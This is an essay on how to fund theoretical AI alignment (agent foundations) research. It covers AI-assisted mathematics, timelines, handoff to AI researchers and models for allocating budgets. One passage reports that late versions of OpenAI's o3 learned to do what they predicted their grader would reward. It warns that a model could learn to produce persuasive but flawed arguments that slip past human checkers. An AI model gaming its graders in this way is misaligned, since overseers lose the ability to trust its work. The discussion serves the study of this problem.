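A contributor to *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 online discussion, explains why this work is hard. Decision theorists want to say what would follow if some mathematical fact were false, because an agent that can predict its own choice has to consider what would happen if it chose differently. But a false mathematical fact has no real consequences to study. Before there is anything to prove, someone has to do the philosophical work of listing the properties that such imaginary consequences should have. Other problems in the field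 are about arbitrary computer programs, which vary so much that hardly anything can be proved about all of them. The contributor thinks progress is possible, but people would have to make the problems tractable without losing what made them relevant to AI.

Mathematicians who use AI every day describe a similar division. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) says AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours, but estimates that it raises productivity across the whole job by only about 50%. The job also includes thinking of theorems worth proving, writing things down and reorganising them until they are clear, and AI is still bad at some of this.

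If AI did a third of the work instantly and none of the rest, one would expect a 50% gain in speed. Suppose a theory needs ten steps in sequence, and each takes a year, including four months for proofs. If AI makes the proofs instant, the theory takes six years and eight months instead of ten years. This is a real improvement, but too small for a programme with a 2028 deadline.

The mathematician Mark Braverman thinks the remaining work will always belong to people. He argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) that most theorems matter only because people care about them, so a machine can help explore questions but can't decide which of them matter to us. His argument is convincing for pure mathematics, but less so for AI safety. Whether a definition helps developers recognise a dangerous system isn't a matter of taste, and an AI could in principle be better than people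 at finding such a definition.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston as saying that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. If that is true of mathematics, it is even more true of deconfusion, because a 200-page proof about agents that no one has absorbed leaves developers as confused as they were before. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) describes a future in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI is far better than people at mathematics, but he says he isn't predicting it.

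But if proofs become easy to produce, good definitions should also become easier to find. People often discover that a definition is bad by proving that it has absurd consequences. It took some ingenuity, for example, to see that the agent that searches for proofs about its own actions would end up taking $5 instead of $10. A theorist with a powerful prover could propose a definition of rational choice in the evening, ask for a case in which an agent that satisfies it does something stupid, and perhaps have an answer by morning. She might test fifty definitions in the time it used to take to reject one. She would still have to think of the definitions and recognise which consequences are absurd.

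### Preparing the questions

In late December 2024, *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* predicted that within months AI would be nearly superhuman at writing Lean proofs but still poor at long independent projects, so progress would depend for a while on how well people could ask questions. It proposed that theorists prepare by agreeing on formal definitions of the things they study and by each writing a bank of 100 to 1,000 questions, so that they would not waste a week or two wondering what to ask. It also required proofs to be formal, because models tend to hide the gaps in arguments they can't complete.

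The forecast was about a year too early but right about the direction. The preparations went less well. The proposal's author, an undergraduate, spent a few weeks learning Lean and found that nobody had formalised most of what was needed, including Nash equilibria and much of computational complexity theory. The project quickly grew too big for one person, and time ran out when the winter break ended.

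Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement means what people think it means. This is a small worry for OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the relevant function, so there is little room for rigging it, as Leech and colleagues remark. Theorists have no such standard definition of an agent, a goal or a trustworthy successor. A proof that an AI will "defer to its operators" is therefore only about the formula chosen to represent deference, which may not match what people mean by the word.

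People have since used AI to write the questions too. A mathematician preparing a survey of mathematics for AI safety had Claude and GPT generate more than 100 pages of open problems, grouped them into eight research agendas, and published them for other mathematicians to work on. Now that AI can supply questions, the field may well run short of people who can tell which ones would matter if answered.

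### Trying AI on agent foundations

There is little public evidence about how well AI does this kind of research. The best account is *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026), in which a theorist describes working with a colleague who tries to pass something to a language model about once a day. The models are good at finding known facts, often write useful code, and occasionally complete a proof that is technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything new they are "almost always useless", because they string together words that sound relevant but make no sense.

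This is one team's experience, and the two were still testing the newest models, which they already considered better at what earlier ones did fairly well. Models have kept improving since. Still, the report fits what mathematicians say about the difference between proving and inventing. The gap may close more slowly than the one in theorem proving, where models could practise on problems whose answers a computer could check.

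AI has done better when a person already knew what to ask for. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 478* how Resolution, an AI safety startup, used agents to formalise a major theorem about singularities, the points where a geometric shape is not smooth. The theorem is used in a theory of how neural networks learn. A researcher and some agents first wrote a 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature. Other agents then carried it out in about a week, producing 600,000 lines of Lean at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of the theory.

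This concerns how networks learn, not what agents are, so it isn't agent foundations, but it does show what AI currently needs from people. The AI agents could work for a week with little supervision because mathematicians had already settled the theorem's statement and how to prove it. Nobody could write a similar 112-page plan for Vingean reflection.

### Leaving instructions for the machines

Even a theory that people can't finish might help them tell AI what to work on. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that any progress on a line of research makes it easier to hand over to AI researchers when they arrive. The better people already understand a theory, the better they can direct an AI to extend it. If they have no unfinished agendas to offer, they will have to rely on the AI's judgement about what is worth studying. Nesov therefore thinks it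 is reasonable to work on research that would take people decades to complete, even if they have only years or months before the handoff.

Nesov argues that human work now can raise the chance of a theory being ready, because AI will do the later stages quickly if people have done the early ones. His argument requires a period in which AI can do excellent research and still follows people's directions, but it doesn't require long timelines.

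The case for starting now also depends on the unfinished work being good. One of Nesov's critics, who thought short timelines made such work about ten times less useful, also worried that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas, and that AI researchers might do better with less guidance of higher quality. This worry is fair, given how little agreement there is about whether agent foundations is on the right track. But a record of failed attempts can also be useful. For example, an AI that knows why proof-searching agents take the $5 can avoid repeating that mistake. Another reader suggested that, if AI help is coming soon, people should focus on how to verify an approach and whether it could work at all. That would favour a small pilot over a large programme, with most of the theorems left for AI to prove.

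Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that somebody has to want the research done. AI agents will work on whatever their company's leaders choose, or on whatever the agents choose if the leaders let them. If the leaders don't respect a line of research, the agents probably won't pursue it, and the human work will be wasted. Theorists should therefore put much of their effort into making their work credible and agreeing on how it would help. They might also need good relations with AI companies, which for a time may hire human experts to supervise large numbers of AI agents.

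John Wentworth disagreed. No company has been able to keep its best models to itself for long, and only one company needs to sell access for outsiders to have nearly the best AI available. They can then run their own research without anyone's permission. He thought theorists should spend less effort persuading the companies and more learning to use AI researchers well.

Another commenter answered that the companies still control most of the computing power. Once AI can automate research, they may use much more of it for their own projects, and outsiders' research will be too slow to matter. Safety research has to stay ahead of other AI research, so finishing a theory faster doesn't help if other people finish a dangerous AI faster still. Wentworth doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold back alignment research.

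The evidence since then favours Wentworth on the price of theory. A result costs $1,000 to $11,000, and a week of formalisation costs $135,000, so a small nonprofit can afford a lot of mathematics. These prices could rise if the companies keep their chips for themselves, and a search for new concepts might need far more computation than a search for proofs.

The evidence on access is less favourable to him. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal models, and Anthropic and OpenAI found their recent weaknesses in cryptography with models they haven't released. A third participant in the debate foresaw something similar, suggesting that companies might stop selling their best models once those models are dangerous enough in cyberattacks, or sell them only to large, vetted customers. Even a short delay can matter when progress speeds up. If AI improves at ten times its former pace,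 outsiders who are three months behind will be missing what used to be two and a half years of progress.

So Jurkovic's advice seems sound even if Wentworth is right about most years. Explaining why their work matters takes theorists little effort, and they may need a company's permission just when AI could help them most.

### Who can tell whether the answer is right?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a more basic problem in 2025. He argued that conceptual research on alignment is harder to automate safely than empirical research, because the quality of conceptual work is harder to check. If an AI produces evidence that a training method makes models more honest, researchers can rerun the experiment, but to check an AI-generated definition of a goal, they have to read the argument for it and decide whether they are convinced.

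An AI with bad intentions could exploit this, but the same problem could arise without them. Late versions of OpenAI's o3 had learned to do what they predicted their grader would reward. A model that learned philosophy from human graders in the same way might become extremely good at writing arguments that people like. Checking the proofs in Lean would not help, because the error would be in the choice of definition, and every proof that followed could be correct.

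Carlsmith suggests automating the empirical research first, then using its results to make AI trustworthy enough for conceptual work. This order is reasonable and gives the funder some reason to wait. But it takes time, and in a fast takeoff the companies might need answers to the conceptual questions before they had finished both steps.

It also gives the funder a reason to support human theorists now, mainly as future judges of AI's work rather than as producers of theory. The commenter who debated Kidd considered this the best case for the field but still hesitated to bet on it, because nobody knows how much of the remaining work requires new concepts and how much is routine work with existing ones. Nobody knows, either, how quickly human experts, who might judge an AI's early ideas well, would lose that ability as its ideas go further beyond anything people have developed.

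Conceptual work is hard to check whether a person or an AI produces it, which is awkward for defenders of the field. Open Philanthropy's reviewers disagreed about whether a graduate student could have produced one of MIRI's papers in a day or two. If experts can't agree on the quality of each other's work, they may not agree about an AI's. A funder who wants experts to be able to judge AI's work later should probably pay them to practise now, for example by assessing AI-written arguments with planted mistakes. This would show which experts catch errors and which are taken in by good prose, though not whether a new definition is the right one.

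### Waiting until there is a pause

The same commenter proposed starting long-term research only after governments have secured a pause. A pause would give everyone more time, so plans that take years to produce results would make sense. Until then, the decisive period still seems likely to be close, and people should work on things that can help during it.

This is good advice for a large programme but less good for a small one, because it takes time to find and train people who can use a pause. If that takes two years, a three-year pause leaves them one year to work. AI would shorten the delay, since even today's models could prove theorems for a new team, but the team would still have to learn which theorems to ask for.

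Supporting eight theorists for two years before a possible long pause would cost a funder $4.8 million, at $2.4 million a year, whether or not the pause happens. If the chance of a pause is 20%, that works out to $24 million for each pause in which the group is useful. This is less than the UK's Alignment Project is spending on its first 60 grants, and a government that had stopped the most valuable industry in the world would probably think a two-year head start was worth the money. If the chance is only 2%, the figure is $240 million, and the commenter's advice looks much better.

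Recruitment is another reason to start now, because many mathematicians are deciding what to do with the rest of their careers. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic reports that senior researchers are leaving for AI companies, often without having thought about the dangers for five minutes, and that colleagues who used to stare at him in disbelief now ask what they should do. By Ord's reasoning, recruitment should happen early. If the field waits for a pause, the people it needs may already have taken other jobs.

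Mathematicians may be hard to recruit, though. One researcher in that discussion doubts that anyone can get them to work on the parts of the problem that matter, because those parts require spending years on vague questions. The academic mainly hoped to persuade mathematicians not to join the AI companies, and thought that bringing them into alignment research would be much harder.

### Which years should a funder plan for?

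A funder who can't predict when powerful AI will arrive should consider both how likely each possible date is and how much her money could achieve at that date. The research organisation Forethought calls the second factor leverage, and its *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) explains why aiming at the most likely date could be a mistake.

Its researchers compare three cases, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 case, the problem is more neglected and the risk of an AI takeover is higher, so each person working on the problem can reduce that risk by more. By 2035, the field would have had time to grow, learn more and find good uses for its money.

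Forethought's researchers also ask how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. They think a handful of people would be more likely to seize control in the 2027 case, and authoritarian governments would be more likely to lead in AI by 2045. By their two sets of guesses, preventing a takeover is worth 29% or 54% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. A project aimed at 2027 is therefore justified only if it reduces the risk by that much more than it would in 2035. They think people with the right experience who can start immediately probably meet this standard, but funders probably don't. Forethought calls this a rough research note, and its researchers admit that on another day they might have judged a different case to have the best future.

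This division between workers and funders is awkward for agent foundations, which suits the 2035 case much better than the 2027 one. The work that experienced people can do for 2027 is mostly applying existing methods, and theory has very few of those.

Suppose a funder gives 2027 a 50% chance and 2035 a 25% chance. Without help from AI, theory has a 1% chance of being ready for the earlier date and a 10% chance for the later one, and success is worth 1.3 times as much in 2035. The two cases contribute

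2027: 0.5 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.005

2035: 0.25 × 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.0325

The later date matters more than six times as much, even though she thinks it is only half as likely. She should therefore choose theorists for what they could achieve by 2035, and not be too discouraged that they will have nothing to show in 2027.

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world, and that this matters even more for how a community divides its work than for what each person does. Some people can prepare for 2027 while others prepare for 2035, as long as each group knows which date it is working towards.

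If Nesov is right about the handoff, theorists may not have to choose. Suppose AI could take over an unfinished theory in 2027 and raise its chance of being ready from 1% to 10%. The earlier date would then contribute 0.05, more than the later one. But a theorist preparing for the handoff would work differently from one who expects to finish the theory herself by 2035. She would write down definitions, dead ends and tests that an AI could use, and would not work on the long proofs.

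## How large a share of funding does the argument justify?

A funder who hopes that theory will be ready by 2035 still has to decide how much of her budget to give it. Nobody knows which approach will make AI safe, but that uncertainty alone isn't a good reason to spread money across several.

A player guesses the colour of each card drawn from a well-shuffled deck that is 70% red and 30% blue. Guessing red 70% of the time, to match the deck, gives the right answer in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, while always guessing red gives it in 70%. The player is unsure about every card either way, but spreading the guesses makes the results worse.

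Research money works the same way if each dollar achieves as much as the one before, so a funder has no reason to split it between experiments and theory. Suppose experiments matter in 80% of futures. People need theory in the other 20%, but it applies to their AI in only a tenth of those, or 2% of all futures. If a dollar does equal good wherever it helps, the funder should spend everything on experiments. She should switch entirely to theory only if a dollar of it did more than 40 times as much good in its futures as a dollar of experiments does in theirs.

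People spread their savings because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling their money would help. But for a funder who wants to make a disaster less likely, a one-percentage-point fall in the risk is worth the same whichever research achieved it.

### What diminishing returns change

The reason to split a budget is the one Kitcher gave for dividing scientific labour, that an approach usually gets less out of each addition as it grows. A logarithm is a simple way to represent this, because each doubling of spending then adds the same benefit. If the funder spends *E* on experiments and *T* on theory, the total benefit is

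*a* ln(*E*) + *b* ln(*T*)

where *a* and *b* are the chances that each kind of research matters. An extra dollar adds *a*/*E* if she spends it on experiments and *b*/*T* if she spends it on theory. She should move money between them until these are equal, which gives theory a share of *b*/(*a* + *b*).

The inputs here are illustrations, not estimates. With the cautious numbers above, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so theory gets about 2% of the budget. A more optimistic funder might think that people will need theory in half of futures and that it will apply in a quarter of those. Then *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.125 and the share is 20%. Of the 604 technical safety staff in the growth analysis, the cautious share would be about 15 people and the optimistic one about 120. Agent foundations has eight, so both funders would conclude that the field should grow.

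But they would conclude this partly because they chose a logarithm, and using ln(*T*) assumes from the start that theory deserves some money. As *T* approaches zero, *b*/*T* grows without limit, so the first dollar spent on theory is infinitely valuable however small *b* is. A funder who gave astrology a one-in-a-million chance of aligning AI would have to give astrologers about $125 out of every $100 million.

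To avoid this, we can replace ln(*T*) with ln(1 + *T*/5) and set the budget at 100. The first unit of theory now adds about *b*/5. With the cautious numbers that is 0.004, while taking the unit away from experiments loses *a*/100 = 0.008, so theory should get nothing. With the optimistic numbers, the best amount is

*T* = (100*b* − 5*a*)/(*a* + *b*) = (12.5 − 2.5)/0.625 = 16

The formula also implies that theory gets funding only if *b* is more than a twentieth of *a*.

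Returns to theory might also rise at the start, as in Kitcher's model of critical mass. If the first 10 units produce nothing and the same curve begins after that, the optimistic funder should spend 24 units, more than before. Spending less than about 14 would be worse than spending nothing.

| Returns to theory | Amount for theory out of 100, cautious numbers | Amount for theory out of 100, optimistic numbers |
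|---|---|---|
| Constant, and equal to those of experiments | 0 | 0 |
| ln(*T*) | 2 | 20 |
| ln(1 + *T*/5) | 0 | 16 |
| Nothing from the first 10, then the same curve | 0 | 24 |

Both sets of numbers leave out the chance that the theory arrives too late. If the optimistic funder gives the theory a one-in-five chance of being ready in time, *b* falls to 0.025, and the 16 in the table drops to exactly zero.

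Larger budgets strengthen the case for funding theory, because the best experiments already have money. With the cautious numbers and ln(1 + *T*/5), theory should get nothing until the budget passes 200, but about 5 of a budget of 400. Budgets are growing fast. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Only part of that would go to AI safety, but a cautious funder who was right not to fund theory in 2024 may now have reason to.

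The right share also depends on what other people spend. The curve ln(1 + *T*/5) gives the same answers as a plain logarithm of total theory spending when others already spend 5 on theory. Suppose they also spend 500 on experiments. The cautious funder should then give theory about 10 of her own 100, which would still leave it with only about 2% of everybody's spending.

### Covering different assumptions

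An older argument for supporting theory doesn't use probabilities. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, compared the assumptions of different groups of safety researchers. They disagreed about whether advanced AI would resemble existing systems, how abstractly to treat each problem, and whether people should define a concept such as harm directly or let an AI learn it from examples. Some imagined one unified agent, while others imagined many separately trained parts that could check each other.

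Krakovna argued that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions, because this makes it more likely that at least some researchers will be right. She described MIRI's work as somewhat controversial but quite useful, since it relied on "a unique combination of assumptions."

This is an argument about diminishing returns, since the first team to explore an assumption adds much more coverage than the tenth. It is a good reason to fund some theorists, but it doesn't show how many. It also doesn't always favour theory. Her list of neglected assumptions included AI made of separate parts and less popular learning methods, such as ones that imitate evolution. She also thought that research on reward hacking was too abstract and needed more experiments, like those Højmark and colleagues have since done on o3.

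Whether an assumption is "reasonable" also depends on how probable it is. Progress with neural networks since 2017 has made it less likely that advanced AI will look nothing like existing systems, and a funder has to decide how unlikely an assumption can become before she stops funding research based on it.

### Enough to keep learning

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey argued that funders should support enough theory that people are reasonably likely to find out if it is more important than it looks. He saw no strong case for funding more than that. His rule sets an amount of theory, not a share of the budget.

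By the same reasoning as for the pilot programme, spending on theory needn't rise with the field's budget. If a dozen theorists can keep the question open when the field has $100 million, they can also do so when it has $1 billion. At $300,000 each, 10 to 20 theorists would cost $3 million to $6 million a year. That is 1% to 2% of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, and well under 1% of what it expected to commit in 2026.

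The rule should also influence which theorists get funded. Dewey thought it would be very informative to try using a complete theory of reasoning to explain, predict or fix faults in a real AI system. Success at this was the thing most likely to make him more optimistic. A funder who follows his rule should therefore prefer theorists who test their theorems on trained agents, as Richens and colleagues did, to those who only refine the definition of an ideal agent.

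The rule is least helpful if advanced AI turns out to be very different from existing systems, which is the case where many defenders most want a hedge. Dewey admitted that he didn't know how to gain much evidence about that case, and a funder can't pay to keep learning about something she can't study through current research. If a new kind of AI is her main reason for supporting theory, she has to guess how much to give, as in the model.

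### Every neglected idea can call itself a hedge

Supporters of almost any unpopular agenda can say that it might turn out to matter and that the stakes are enormous. *Epistemics* (2025), a post from the blog Reflective Altruism, calls this kind of argument "the nontrivial probability gambit". It quotes the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. Even if he is right, his argument can't help a funder choose between ways of making AI safe, because the stakes are the same for all of them. She has to compare how likely each is to work and how much her money would add.

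A plain logarithm makes the problem worse. Ten agendas that each had a *b* of 0.02 would together receive 20% of the budget, and forty would receive half. Theorists could double their share by splitting agent foundations in two and claiming the original 2% for each half. To prevent this, agendas that would help in the same futures should compete for the same money.

The closest competitors are other mathematical theories. In the comments on *What just happened?*, one reader named several lines of theoretical work that seem real to her, though developers can't use them yet. They include singular learning theory, which studies how networks learn and includes a theorem that Resolution's agents formalised, and computational mechanics, which studies what a system must remember about the past to predict the future. She also mentioned game theory with many agents and work that uses causal diagrams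 to define what an agent is. Ngo replied that he counts the last two as agent foundations. He took the list as evidence for theory in general, because work on existing models has received far more money and attention.

Researchers can test theories of learning on existing networks, so a funder can see whether the theories are failing. If advanced AI continues to be made of neural networks and the main danger is that repairs hide faults, funding these theories looks like a better use of money than funding agent foundations. The theories would probably be less useful if somebody invented a very different kind of AI.

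Formal verification means proving that a program does what a written specification requires. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified seL4, the small core of an operating system. The proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. AI has since greatly reduced the work that proofs require, so verification is a far better use of money than it was when MIRI began. Engineers can use it to secure the computers on which an AI runs, whatever kind of AI it is. But nobody can verify that an AI has good goals until somebody defines a good goal precisely, which is one aim of agent foundations. Verification is also less neglected than agent foundations, since ARIA's £59 million programme supports closely related work.

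Policies that buy time are the broadest hedge, because almost every other approach works better with more time. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of AI safety, include speed limits for AI, certification of data centres, liability laws and off-switches. *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), an essay on the risks of AI, argues that small improvements in the safety of companies' models do far less good than warning people about the danger. If developers are far from being able to trust a very powerful AI, a slightly safer one may still be disastrous, so it's better to stop them from building it for now.

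Theory needs a policy like this more than most research does, but the policy also makes theory more valuable. Theory's contribution through a pause depends on the chance of the pause multiplied by the chance that theorists finish during it, so doubling either chance would double the product. Doubling the number of theorists would cost about $2.4 million a year and would probably less than double their chance of finishing, but doubling the chance of an international pause is likely to cost far more. A few million dollars for theory can therefore be well spent even if policy deserves much more money in total.

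### When funders think alike

Several funders can end up making the same bet. One of Ngo's readers thinks that one dominant funder has strongly distorted AI safety research and created conflicts of interest, and expects the same to happen in the next wave of donations. Another thinks the number of funders mattered less than the main funder's strong agenda, which conflicted with that of the field's founders.

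Suppose a reviewer is as accurate as the earlier pilot, which looked good 60% of the time when a theory was useful and 20% of the time when it wasn't. If three funders all rely on that reviewer, there is a 40% chance that none of them supports a useful theory. If they judge independently and equally well, that chance falls to 0.4³, or about 6%, but the chance that at least one of them supports a useless theory rises from 20% to 49%. This trade-off is worthwhile for small grants, where a mistake wastes little money, but not for large programmes, which should have to convince more than one funder.

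Experts can also collectively overlook good work. Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance for philosophy, because a few philosophers who had seriously examined it thought so. Yet it had convinced far fewer philosophers than he would have expected, which he put down to social dynamics and poor communication. He doubted that this also explained AI researchers' lack of interest in MIRI's other theoretical work, but a funder who relied on general opinion would have rejected both.

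*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a platform that tries to make use of different judgements. Each evaluator ranks projects and says how much to give each one before the next dollar would do as much good elsewhere. This is the model's rule, applied with personal judgement instead of a formula. Funders choose which evaluators to follow. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost, and none can veto another's grant. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. His evaluators included Yudkowsky and Soares, who now expect agent foundations to come too late.

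*Lightcone Commons: what I funded and why* (2026) is one evaluator's account of that round. His choices were among the most unusual, and people told him this was probably why he got to direct about $5 million. Under this system, an unusual list attracts more money because nobody else shares the cost of what is on it. But between 30% and 40% of his money went to people he was close to or had some other conflict of interest with, which he disclosed to the funders. He gave 53% to policy and only 4% to AI safety work, which he suspects sometimes subsidises AI research, so his independence did little for theory.

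*We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that AI safety is shorter of people who can judge grants than of money. It says every funder has to map the field from scratch, and proposes a public map. A shared list of projects and budgets would save a lot of work. Shared reviews are riskier, because funders who read the same reviews will tend to make the same mistakes.

Krakovna mentioned the cheaper remedy of rejecting weak proposals and holding a lottery among the rest. If AISI's reviewers, for example, could tell good proposals from bad but couldn't reliably rank the good ones, drawing the 60 winners at random from the shortlist would have lost little. It would also have given projects that didn't suit the reviewers' taste a fair chance.

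Funders can also lose their money at the same time. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations, and Stan points out that independent scrutiny of the companies would then depend on their value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, also have much of their wealth tied up in AI.

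Another person suggested to Chen that this might not matter, because money would be worth much less after a crash. That may be true of work on dangers expected next year. But a crash would probably come with slower AI progress, which would give theorists the time they need just as their funders became poorer. A funder who wants theory done in that case should pay for it in advance, while AI companies are still valuable. Supporting eight theorists for ten years would cost $24 million.

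### Is the calculation an excuse?

Ngo distrusts this way of deciding. In *What just happened?*, he argues that the future could go so many ways that people can always find one in which their favourite project does good on the margin. His main example is the argument that slow progress now leads to a dangerous jump later, because unused resources pile up. Some safety researchers used it to defend faster progress in software, and others used it to defend more investment. Each group assumed that something else would still hold AI back. Together, they helped to speed up almost every part of AI development.

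He compares such people to an investor who believes the stock market is in a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts. Clients should be sceptical of that promise, and every investor who thinks this way makes the bubble bigger.

The criticism applies to the model above. Nobody can measure its inputs, and we got answers from 0 to 24 by trying a few plausible curves. A funder could sincerely arrive at 20% or at nothing, depending on whether they enjoy mathematics or find it pointless.

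Ngo recommends choosing as if many other people would make the same choice, and favouring research that rewards deep investigation over research that mainly seems helpful on the margin. He thinks research is reliably valuable when people of integrity do it and aim for deep scientific understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a similar worry about research into how networks work, where some researchers want to measure progress by results on practical safety tasks. It argues that people who try both to understand a network and to improve a score end up prioritising the score. This supports keeping a separate budget for understanding, so that it doesn't compete every year with work that produces quick results.

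One reader objected to Ngo's approach on the grounds that people can choose convenient principles as easily as convenient forecasts. Another replied that a community finds it harder to change its principles, whereas forecasts change all the time, so people can always find a new excuse in them. A third doubted that basic science is so reliably good, since penicillin and better crops came largely from tinkering and atomic physics led to the bomb. This reader saw only a 55% or 60% chance that the world benefits from getting a given major advance sooner.

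A member of one research group said that in early 2023 the group had several ideas for making language models more capable, but kept them private and worked on a theory of agents made up of other agents. By this account, the group then had trouble keeping its people and raising money, because nobody gives a group credit for harmful work it decides not to do. Researchers can follow Ngo's advice for long only if some funder has already decided to value understanding.

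His advice doesn't single out agent foundations either. He also admires Anthropic's early work on what happens inside neural networks, and singular learning theory aims at deep understanding too. A funder who accepts his principle still has to divide her money among these areas, and will probably ask what a little more would achieve in each.

But Ngo also wants people to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to say so when those beliefs change. A funder could do this and still use the model by publishing her estimates of *a*, *b* and how quickly returns fall before calculating how much to give, then keeping that amount fixed for several years. When Open Philanthropy greatly increased its annual support for MIRI, outsiders had little way to tell what had changed its mind. If it had published such estimates, they could have asked which one had changed.
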